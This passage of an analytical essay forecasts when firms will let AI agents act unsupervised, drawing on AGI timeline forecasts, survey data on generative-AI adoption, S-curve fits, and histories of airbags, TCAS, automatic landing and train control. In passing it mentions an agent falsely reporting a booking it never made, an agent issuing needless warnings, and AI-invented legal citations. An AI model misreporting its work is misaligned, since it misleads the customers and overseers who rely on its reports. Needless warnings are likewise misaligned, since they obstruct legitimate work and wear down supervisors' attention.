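Their forecasts have moved later and then earlier. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. By November 2025 those medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They then focused on a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.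 The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by the summer the forecasts were slightly earlier still.

At first their model for this milestone relied on METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. Nobody could tell what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, so the authors added methods based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at the milestone and *D* the time in which uplift minus one doubles, then:

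time to milestone = *D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5 months, which give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. The hardest number to estimate is *u*, the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in a survey. With the other values fixed, an uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13. The disagreement about *u* therefore moves the date by less than two years if growth is exponential, as the formula assumes.

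Extending trends has sometimes worked better than caution. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped to write, finds that forecasts of test scores were roughly right. It finds one large miss, an underestimate of AI companies' revenue, which it says happened because forecasters did not extend the trend. But revenue is little evidence about unsupervised operation, and the Automated Coder is an event inside AI companies, which don't need permission to use their own models. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what will happen if things go as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecast for hospitals or railways would also need to include the wait for permission.

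Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 expected a much later arrival. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century. The difference between the milestones is too small to explain a gap of two decades.

### What both camps expect before 2030

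In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two camps. It grew partly out of a two-day workshop where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the interfaces and routines to use them. They think AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be much surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expect AI to be reliable enough to be useful where a person can reasonably verify its work, but think it may still be unusable in 2029 in settings that demand high assurance.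 They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

*AI 2027* predicts that developers will fix AI agents' unreliability, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

For agents in ordinary firms up to 2029, then, the choice between these two camps matters less than their titles suggest. Their agreement deserves some caution, though, because a handful of people can share a mistake. The same people also expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that by 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, so their view of capability already looks too cautious. But a proof that others can check is weak evidence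 against their view of reliability in everyday tasks.

### What a panel of experts compares AI with

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). The researchers also asked for written reasons, so the survey shows which comparisons people use.

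One question directly compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that AI's impact will at least equal that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car, and a 32% chance that it will at least equal that of a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. The public gave 43% and 22%. These answers concern the size of AI's impact, so an expert could rank AI with electricity and have no view on whether it will take 40 years, as electricity did.

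The panel's first three surveys did not ask when firms will let agents act unsupervised. The closest question with a safety-critical element asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in robotaxis, meaning cars that need no human driver within set conditions. The researchers estimated the share at 0.27% in late 2024. The table gives the median forecasts and the yearly growth they imply.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | Yearly growth to 2027 | Yearly growth, 2027 to 2030 |
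|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | ×3.0 | ×1.4 |
| Public | 5% | 12% | ×2.6 | ×1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | ×1.9 | ×1.6 |
| Dan Mayland, one superforecaster | 2.2% | 17.3% | ×2.0 | ×2.0 |

Mayland, who also worked on the study, explained his figures to Matt Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He looked at the S-curves of various technologies, judged that robotaxis were near the start of the steep part, and doubled their share each year in his forecast. He attributed his lower figure for 2027 to the slow work of expanding city by city and dealing with one regulation after another. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

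In their written reasons, the experts relied mostly on the history of robotaxis, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Those with high forecasts pointed out that Waymo was more than doubling every year, and that technologies tend to improve quickly once people use them in the real world. Those with low forecasts described an industry "notorious historically for overpromising and snail-like progress", and doubted that success in Phoenix would carry over to Boston or New York. Both accounts are accurate, but the optimists looked at growth since the service began, while the pessimists looked at the years of missed promises before it. The growth rate is more relevant for a service that already operates, but the missed promises are more relevant for agents that nobody yet lets act alone.

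Forecasters made a wider mix of comparisons when asked about office work. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Respondents who expected white-collar jobs to grow cited earlier upheavals in labour, after which people did different work. Those who expected a decline argued that language models do symbolic work, which past machines did not. In the panel's fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some respondents foresaw a financial bubble, while others expected agents to raise companies' revenue without extra staff.

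The panel's question on mathematics shows how much a base rate depends on where the count begins. The question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a cash prize. Many sceptics reasoned from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Mayland thought even that rate too generous, since the problems were about 100 years old on average, but he gave a 40% chance for 2030 because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company was close to a solution. For 2027 he gave only 2%, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and recognition, so a proof published in 2026 could not count before 2028.

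### Driverless cars and work that people can check

Forecasters who compare agents with safety-critical systems usually choose driverless cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, has made this comparison.

Christiano lost his bets on driverless cars, but he objects to using them as a model for most work. He argues that most driving is easy and that the skill lies in not failing during the rare dangerous moments. A driver makes many snap decisions without being able to check them first, whereas a software engineer can think about her code and test it before anyone relies on it. In many jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as risks of disaster. Christiano therefore sees no good reason to expect reliability to slow the automation of software engineering as much as it slowed driverless cars.

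He also rejects the idea that driving is an easy problem AI should solve before harder office work. Evolution has made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving could be at least as hard for a machine as engineering.

A little arithmetic shows when checking makes an unreliable agent worth using. Suppose a person needs *t* minutes to do a task and *c* minutes to check the agent's attempt, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If she redoes every failure herself, her average time is:

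*c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

The agent saves time whenever *c*, the time needed to check its work, is less than *p* × *t*, where *p* is the probability that the work is right and *t* is the time the task takes by hand. For a customer reply that takes ten minutes to write and one to check, an agent that is right 80% of the time cuts the average to three minutes. For a ten-minute task that takes nine minutes to check, an agent that is right 95% of the time cuts it only to nine and a half. Checking time matters more here than the agent's reliability. Programming benefits most, because tests run automatically and a programmer can restore the previous version.

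The objection is weaker in professional work where checking is slow or uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is easy to judge whether an AI has sorted legal requests correctly, but that a legal filing has no single correct answer and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. People also skip checks. The AI Futures Project mentions lawyers who cited cases their AI had invented, which a quick search would have caught.

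Checking also becomes the bottleneck as agents get faster. One of the panel's experts compared AI's effect on the economy with a surge in world shipping, which makes a narrow Suez Canal much more costly. If agents write ten times as many contracts, the people who read them limit how many can be used. Firms will then be tempted to drop the check, but they can't do so safely until agents are highly reliable. Christiano's argument therefore supports early dates for supervised deployment more than for unsupervised operation, except where a machine can do the checking.

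On long tasks, AI agents face some of the same difficulty as self-driving cars. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If tests reveal each error as it happens, the agent can retry and the problem mostly disappears. If an error stays hidden, as when an agent reports a booking it never made, the customer may not find out until they get to the airport.

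Some jobs also depend on vigilance as much as driving does. Anaesthetists and railway signallers have long quiet periods in which a rare lapse can kill, and they cannot undo the mistake. Even in these fields, much of the work is paperwork that a colleague can check. A forecaster should therefore apply Christiano's objection to single actions rather than whole occupations. If a pharmacy's agent orders too many bandages, the staff can send them back, but if it releases the wrong dose, the patient may take it before anyone notices.

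## How fast consumer software spreads and what the figures measure

Forecasters who expect AI agents to spread like smartphones or search engines rely on adoption figures, but those figures measure different things. Companies often report accounts or downloads. Surveys may report how many people say they use a product, how many used it in the past week, or how many hours they spent on it. Generative AI appears to have spread very fast when measured by accounts, downloads or users, but much more slowly when measured by hours of use.

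### Who counts as a user

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. It used an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, with wording copied from a 1984 government survey about computers. The survey asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar question about use outside work. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month can truthfully answer yes to these questions.

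In the first results, which the St. Louis Fed published in September 2024, 39.4% of adults used generative AI that August.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Who counts as a user | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | Adults 18–64 who said they used a computer at work or at home | 20% after 3 years, 70% after 22 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | People of all ages, estimated largely from subscriber data | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 |
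| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Adults 18–64 who said they used it at work or elsewhere | 39% after about 2 years |

Nearly all of generative AI's lead over the computer in adoption came from use outside work. In late 2024, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used computers at work in 1984. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%.

The starting dates also affect the result. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would add four years to the computer's adoption time. IP Carrier (2025), an analyst's blog, counts from 1991 and finds that the web took nine years to reach half of Americans. Counting from 1995 gives five years.

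Figures for the smartphone are less reliable. AI Frontier, a website, says smartphones took six years from mass-market launch to reach "40% US adoption", which could refer to owners, users or households. It says the personal computer took 17 years to reach the same mark, while the St. Louis Fed's chart shows about 12. AI Frontier also reports a 70% figure as a share of households, but Bick and colleagues measured it among individual adults.

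Company figures are larger and vaguer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million or more worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, 6 million of ChatGPT's roughly 110 million users paid in January 2024, and 20 million of its 500 million users paid in April 2025, so the paying share fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the average user was generating far more text, perhaps up to 20 times as much over a year, so the falling share does not show that people were using ChatGPT less heavily.

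### From 45% of adults to 6% of working hours

Bick and colleagues have repeated their survey every quarter. The figures below come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) and related series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, and from a summary by the research centre Equitable Growth.

| Measure | Late 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
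| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their jobs in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved, by users' own estimates | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The first row starts at 44.6%, although the survey's original estimate for that month was 39.4%. The survey originally asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions on it. In August 2025 the researchers randomly gave some respondents the question about use first. In that group 88.4% had heard of generative AI, against 79.6% in the group with the old order. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people had denied knowing about it to shorten the survey. They reweighted the 2024 results, which raised reported use by 5 to 6 percentage points. The working paper had found that generative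 AI spread at work as fast as the computer, but after the correction the published article found that it spread faster.

To estimate the share of work hours spent using generative AI, the researchers asked people how many days they had used it in the past week and for how long each day. The answers came in brackets, so they gave only a range. Someone with a 40-hour week who used it on several days but not all, for 15 to 60 minutes a day, spent between 1.3% (two days of 15 minutes) and 10% (four days of an hour) of her work time on it. Across all workers, the first estimate was 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 1% to 7%.

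Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the comparison with computers ignores hours of use and the high price of a computer in the 1980s, and that AI may have spread much more slowly than computers did. The point about price is sound, but nobody can check the point about hours with these surveys, because the 1984 questions did not cover how long people used their computers.

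The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* concludes that more people are using AI and that existing users are using it more. The growth in the number of users is much the larger effect. Hours of use rose by about 54% while weekly users at work rose by about 39%, so average hours per user rose by only about a tenth.

Other surveys differ on the pace. Edison Research's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that the share of American adults using AI each week rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May. Bick and colleagues found a rise from 57.9% to 61.8% over the same months. Edison counts only use in the past week and includes people over 64, so its figure should be lower, but in May it was higher. If Edison's 13-point rise repeated every three months, every American adult would be using AI weekly by early 2027.

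In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. TechInformed reports that a third survey estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be roughly right, since a firm with 50,000 employees counts once in the 18% figure and 50,000 times in the 78% figure.

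### Fitting an S-curve

Forecasters often turn such figures into dates with the logistic curve, the simplest formula for an S-curve. RethinkX's forecast for robotaxis also used an S-curve. The formula is:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *s(t)* is the share of people (or hours) at time *t*, *e* is the constant 2.718, *t₀* is the date at which the share reaches one half, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

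ln[s / (1 − s)] = k(t − t₀)

The left side is −2.2 when *s* is 10% and +2.2 when *s* is 90%, so growing from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*k* years. That is 4.4 years when *k* is 1 per year and 11 years when *k* is 0.4.

Two observations are enough to fit the line. For users of generative AI, the left side rose from −0.22 (44.6%) in August 2024 to +0.48 (61.8%) in May 2026, a gain of 0.70 in 1.75 years, so *k* is about 0.40. For work hours, it rose from −3.15 (4.1%) to −2.70 (6.3%) in about a year and a half, so *k* is about 0.30.

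| | Fitted to users | Fitted to work hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness, *k* | 0.40 per year | 0.30 per year |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 11 years | 15 years |
| Date of 50% | Early 2025 | 2035 |
| Date of 90% | 2030 | 2042 |

The same technology, in the same survey, reaches the halfway mark ten years later when the forecaster counts hours.

Neither column is a good forecast as it stands. The fit to users implies that 10% of American adults were already using generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so real adoption rose more steeply at first and then slowed. The fit to hours is sensitive to small errors. If the 4.1% belongs to February 2025 rather than November 2024, the projected date for half of all hours moves from 2035 to late 2033. Mixing versions of the survey also distorts the fit to users. Starting from the original 39.4% and ending at 61.8% gives a *k* of 0.52, and the 90%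 date comes about a year earlier because of a change in the order of the questions.

The formula's largest assumption is that the share will eventually approach 100%. This is plausible for users but not for hours, since many jobs involve little that a chatbot can help with. To allow for a lower ceiling, the forecaster multiplies the right side of the formula by it. A curve with a ceiling of 20% passes through 4.1% and 6.3% as exactly as the one in the table, but it levels off in the 2030s and never gets near half of all hours. The forecaster can't use early data to choose between the two curves, so the ceiling has to be estimated another way, such as by working out which tasks the technology can do.

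Hours of use are also a poor measure of agents. The survey records how long people spent actively using generative AI, so it doesn't count the time an agent works unattended overnight. If firms handed over whole tasks, hours of use could fall while AI did more work. The share of tasks that agents complete would be a better measure for unsupervised operation.

### Why consumer software spreads quickly

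Consumer software spreads quickly partly because copies cost almost nothing. Early computer users had to buy an expensive machine, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, but anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free.

People can also start using consumer software without anyone's permission. Bick and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 5.4% of firms had adopted generative AI in February 2024, far below the share of workers who said later that year that they used it. They quote Aaron Levie, head of the online storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when employees frustrated with their firms' software signed up for Box themselves and brought it into work. IT departments had little to do with it for the first couple of years.

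Errors in consumer software usually do little harm, and the harm falls on the user. If a chatbot writes a clumsy email, the person who asked for it loses a minute and can see what went wrong.

Software companies can release an improved product to everyone at once. Epoch AI notes that half of eligible iPhones were running a new operating system within about five weeks, and 70% within five months. Developers who pay for Anthropic's models move almost entirely to the newest one within two months.

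Like consumer software, an AI agent that issues refunds can be copied cheaply and updated quickly, but a firm has to authorise it, and its mistakes cost the firm or the customer money.

There is evidence that adoption slows where permission and errors matter more. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026, asking which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed and which they used AI for. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI at work, although one common measure of how much AI could help with a job's tasks predicted 61%. Their work is mostly on screens, so physical work cannot explain the gap. The researchers point to privacy rules and the cost of errors. The rate for licensed practical nurses was even lower, at 10.4%, but this is weaker evidence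 because so much of their work is done by hand.

Even where people can use AI freely, they use it for only part of their work. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, yet fewer than 3% of tasks had rates above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. The researchers call this "widespread but shallow". They expect use to deepen, because people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Learning may explain this, as they suggest, or the keenest users may have started first.

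### The products that failed

Adoption charts mostly show products that succeeded. Epoch AI used data on American households to estimate how long technologies took to reach 70% of homes, and found that the time fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. It fitted this trend only to technologies that had passed 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, which excluded the internet because it had not reached 70% when the data ended in 2005. Epoch AI acknowledges the selection bias but says it does not substantially change its conclusions.

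The bias may well be small when the question is whether successful technologies now spread faster, but it is serious for a forecaster who wants to know when a new product will reach most of its market. Suppose ten apps are launched, four reach half of adults after an average of five years, and six fade away. The five-year average describes only the four that succeeded. The forecast for a new app is a 40% chance of reaching half of adults, in about five years if it does. To estimate that chance, the forecaster has to list every app at launch, including those that are later forgotten.

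Forecasters noticed ChatGPT because it grew so fast. On Epoch AI's trend, extended to 2022, it would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of Americans, but it took less than two. Adding such an exceptional case to a list of successes makes the whole class seem to spread faster than a typical new product does.

### Adoption lags over two centuries

The longest record covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. Comin and Hobijn (2008) fitted a model to these data in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* and estimated that countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, with large differences between technologies and between countries. Stokey said in a 2018 lecture that a later version of their work found shorter lags for more recent technologies.

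A newer study, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding digital technologies and sustainable energy. It gives an average lag of 41 years and also concludes that lags have declined. The drop from 47 years to 41 is not evidence of this, since the two studies cover different technologies and countries. A simple average over the countries that have already adopted a technology also makes the lag for recent inventions look short, because nobody can yet observe a 60-year lag for something invented in 1990.

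These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country, whereas Bick and colleagues start from the first mass-market product and follow the spread within one country. Language models are decades old, so even ChatGPT would have a long lag if measured from invention. Subtracting one kind of figure from the other would therefore be misleading.

Technologies now reach most countries sooner, but how much people use them after they arrive still differs widely. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that differences in adoption lags explain a significant part of why countries' incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity of use explain the divergence in the twentieth. In the newer study, intensity of use in developing economies is about 53% of that in advanced ones.

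## How long earlier safety-critical technologies took

Technologies whose errors can kill have tended to take decades to spread, unlike consumer software. Engineers spent just part of that time making them safe. Lawsuits and arguments over cost took up some of the rest, and with cars, roughly half the delay was the time owners took to scrap their old vehicles. Only some of these causes would slow the spread of AI agents to places like hospital pharmacies or railway control rooms, so a forecaster has to separate them before using the earlier timelines to forecast agents.

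### Six technologies without modern AI

Each of the technologies in the table does one well-defined job. Antilock brakes keep the wheels from locking, and electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Automatic landing brings an aircraft down to the runway. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and gives instructions to climb or descend. Positive train control stops a train that is speeding or about to run into another.

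| Technology | First working version | First approved use | General use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver airbag (US) | Patent application 1952; in cars by the early 1970s | General Motors cars, 1973–76; on sale continuously from 1984 | All new cars and light trucks from September 1998; 95% of vehicles on the road in about 2016 |
| Antilock brakes (US) | 1971, on one Chrysler model | 1971; on sale continuously from 1985 | 95% of vehicles on the road in about 2015 |
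| Electronic stability control (US) | By 1995 | 1995 | All new light vehicles from September 2011; 95% of vehicles on the road in about 2034 |
| Automatic landing | January 1945 | June 1965 in clear weather; November 1968 for fog | Never: crews use it mostly in poor visibility |
| TCAS | 1980s | 1990 | Large US airliners by the end of 1993; large airliners worldwide from 2003 |
| Positive train control (US) | Unclear | Unclear | End of 2020 |

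Most of the dates for cars come from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), which matched each model's equipment with registration records and projected the result forward. The date for stability control comes from the 2024 update of that report. The 95% dates are therefore forecasts, and they count a car as having a feature even if the feature was optional.

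The six technologies differ in how far they act without human supervision. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that TCAS only advises the pilot. It announces a threat 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, and if the danger grows, it issues a command such as "climb", which the pilot carries out by hand. Crews also supervise automatic landings. An airbag fires before anyone could approve it, so its history is a closer comparison for unsupervised AI agents, although deciding when to fire is far simpler than the decisions an agent makes.

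### Litman's table of vehicle technologies

*Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) has a similar list that covers a wider range of car features, and forecasters of driverless cars often rely on it.

| Technology | Years to spread | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 50 (1940s–90s) | 90% in the US, 50% worldwide |
| Airbags | 25 (1973–98) | 100%, because of a federal law |
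| Hybrid engines | More than 25 | Uncertain, about 4% so far |
| Subscription services, such as remote unlocking | 15 | 5–10% |
| Navigation systems | More than 30 | Uncertain, probably over 80% |
| Electric cars | More than 100 | Probably over 80% eventually |

Litman concludes that a new vehicle technology usually takes three to five decades to reach 90% of the cars on the road, and he projects that autonomous vehicles will spread similarly slowly. He attributes this to slow turnover, because cars are expensive and durable, and newer ones last longer.

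Of the six technologies in the table, only airbags are mainly a safety device. Automatic transmissions took until the 1980s to become reliable and affordable, and hybrids add about $5,000 to the price of a car. The table is therefore better evidence of how expensive features spread in expensive products than of how long people take to trust a machine.

The years in the table also leave out most of the turnover that Litman blames. His airbag count stops in 1998, when the law required airbags in all new vehicles but many older ones still had none. His 90% figure for automatic transmissions is also a share of new vehicles. Counting until 95% of vehicles on the road had an airbag would lengthen the 25 years to 43.

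### Where the years went

Some of the delay was technical. Interest in a collision warning for pilots grew in the mid-1950s, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. NASA's *Collision Avoidance System* reports that government and industry groups tested several designs over more than two decades, but the technology of the time was not good enough. The Aircraft Electronics Association describes false alarms and interference with other equipment. A later design used the same signals as air traffic control, but in crowded skies the replies overlapped and became unreadable. Kuchar and Drumm note that pilots who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the system. Supervisors may likewise start to ignore an AI agent that keeps interrupting them with needless warnings.

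Proving that a working device is safe can take much longer than the official approval. Britain formed its Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945, and the unit's work led to a landing system for the Trident airliner that satisfied the civil authorities (Smith, 1981, *The Royal Aircraft Establishment*). *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a notice in an engineering journal, reports that the regulator approved the Trident's automatic flare (the raising of the nose just before touchdown) on 3 June 1965. Eighty passengers landed with it at Heathrow a week later. A post in *Trident Autoland*, a pilots' forum thread, dates the first test landings of the French Caravelle's automatic landing system to March 1963, its approval to November 1968 and its first passenger landing in fog to January 1969. Testing and development took more than five and a half years, and the first passenger landing in fog came two months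 after approval.

The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Piedmont Airlines flew about 2,000 hours of evaluation flights with TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, before regulators in several countries ran wider trials. Those hours were enough to judge whether the system's advice was sensible but too few to measure how many collisions it would prevent, since large jets were having only about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours by the 2000s.

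Accidents sped up some of these technologies. Midair collisions near San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986 kept up the pressure for a collision warning system, which Congress required in 1987. The law took effect quickly because a workable design already existed. Congress extended the original deadline of the end of 1992 by only a year.

Railways took far longer to respond to the same kind of evidence. In 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, after a crew passed a signal to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has pressed for automatic train control since 1970, as the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* recounts. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) counts more than 150 accidents since Darien that such a system would have prevented, with almost 300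 deaths. Congress did not require it until 2008, 38 years after the first recommendation. Metro Magazine reports that the deadline then moved from 2015 to 2018, and to 2020 for some railways. According to the NTSB (2021), those railways met the 2020 deadline, 12 years after the law.

Cost explains part of the difference. Transportation Today quotes a trade association's figure of more than $4 billion for commuter railways alone, plus over $100 million a year to run the system. Railways also had to equip both tracks and trains, whereas an airline could install TCAS one aircraft at a time.

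The new technology might have prevented all of these accidents. People react differently when a device itself causes harm. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes how passenger airbags began to injure and kill children and small adults. By then airbags were popular and required by law, so carmakers and safety groups urged parents to put children in the back seat and worked on gentler designs. An agent that gives a patient a fatal dose before most hospitals have adopted it would not be protected by popularity or a legal requirement. It would also lack an advocate like the NTSB unless someone were counting the human errors that agents could have prevented.

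The history of the airbag was mostly political. The US safety agency first proposed a rule in July 1969 and issued a standard two years later. Court cases, a presidential intervention and changes of government then held it up, and the Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". A new rule in 1984 let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags, and its last deadline fell in September 1998.

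Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, lists the reasons carmakers resisted airbags. They overestimated the cost, sometimes deliberately, by assuming that they would make only a few. People sued them for leaving airbags out, but they worried more about lawsuits over airbags that failed, went off by accident or hurt someone in a minor crash. A firm considering an unsupervised agent has a similar reason to hesitate, because it is easier to blame the firm for what its agent did than for the mistakes its staff would have made without it.

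### Did the law speed up airbags?

Antilock brakes are a useful comparison for judging how much the airbag law achieved. Both devices went on continuous sale in the mid-1980s. Early research did not show that antilock brakes made cars safer, and the US safety agency never required them. Yet the Highway Loss Data Institute found that each device was available on 88% of registered vehicles in 2010, and forecast that antilock brakes would reach 95% in 2015 and airbags in 2016.

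Airbags, which had proven benefits and a legal mandate, therefore spread no faster than a device with neither. The law may still have mattered for the cheapest cars, whose makers had the least reason to add airbags. But buyers were already increasing demand for them. Abeles reports that the three big Detroit carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990, the year before Congress acted, although a 1984 rule was already pushing them to fit some form of automatic protection.

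The similar dates are easier to explain by how slowly Americans replace their cars, which delayed both devices equally.

### Removing replacement from the delay

*New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) estimates how long it takes to replace every vehicle by dividing about 240 million registered vehicles by about 10 million new ones a year. Even if every new car had a feature from the first day, the feature would take at least 24 years to reach every vehicle. The Highway Loss Data Institute made a more careful estimate in 2012 for forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is about to hit the car ahead. If every new car had it from 2013, it would take 21 years, until 2034, for 95% of vehicles to have it.

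A forecaster can exclude vehicle replacement from a past case by counting only the time until every new car has the feature. The further delay, until 95% of vehicles on the road have it, is the wait for old cars to be retired.

| | Driver airbag | Stability control |
|---|---|---|
| On continuous sale | 1984 | 1995 |
| Required on all new vehicles | 1998 | 2011 |
| On 95% of vehicles on the road | 2016 | 2034 |
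| Total delay | 32 years | 39 years |
| Waiting for replacement | 18 years | 23 years |
| Delay that remains | 14 years | 16 years |

Vehicle replacement accounts for 56% of the delay for airbags and 59% for stability control. The full 32 or 39 years is therefore more than twice the part of the delay that could conceivably apply to a software agent.

The remaining 14 and 16 years are also more reliable than the totals. In 2012 the institute expected stability control to reach 95% of vehicles in 2029, but it later changed the date to 2034, probably in part because the newer forecast allows for cars lasting longer. If the date for airbags was also five years too early, their total would rise to 37 years, but the remainder would still be 14, because it depends only on dates that have already passed.

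Counting vehicles also overstates how long a new feature takes to come into wide use. Litman notes that vehicles more than ten years old make up about half of the fleet but only 20% of the miles driven. A feature on every new car is therefore present for most miles driven well before it is in most cars.

Software agents avoid most of this wait, except where they need new equipment. An agent that adjusts drug pumps may have to wait until a hospital buys pumps that accept its commands, and one that directs trains may depend on signals that railways replace every few decades.

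### The wait before the first approved use

Even the remaining 14 and 16 years are weak evidence of when people will trust an agent to act alone, because they are counted from when the public could already buy the device. Drivers of the first cars with stability control were relying on it in 1995. It then gradually spread from luxury models to cheaper ones, so the remaining time mostly reflects price and how often carmakers redesign their models.

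For a question about permission, the relevant wait runs from the first working version to the first approved use. Automatic landing took 20 years, from the first fully automatic landing in 1945 to its use on Trident passenger flights in 1965, and approval for landing in fog took three more. TCAS took 9 years counting from 1981, when the US aviation regulator gave the project its present name, or 16 counting from 1974, when the regulator settled on the basic approach. Airbags took about 21 years from the first patent application to the first sale of cars equipped with them, but an inventor can apply for a patent long before having a working version.

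These waits of 9 to 23 years include many delays that developers of agents can avoid. Engineers in the 1950s had to wait for better electronics, and the Blind Landing Experimental Unit had to test its work by flying real aircraft. A hospital can test a pharmacy agent on thousands of old prescriptions in a day. However, engineers could list the conditions in which an airbag must fire, and no such list is possible for the contents of a patient's record.

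Once approved, a technology could spread quickly. TCAS first flew commercially in 1990 and was on every large US airliner by the end of 1993, because the law required airlines to retrofit it to existing aircraft. An agent that works with a hospital's existing software could spread as quickly if a regulator or insurer required it. Without such a requirement, each hospital would decide for itself, and the slow spread of optional car features might be a better guide.

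### The limits of six cases

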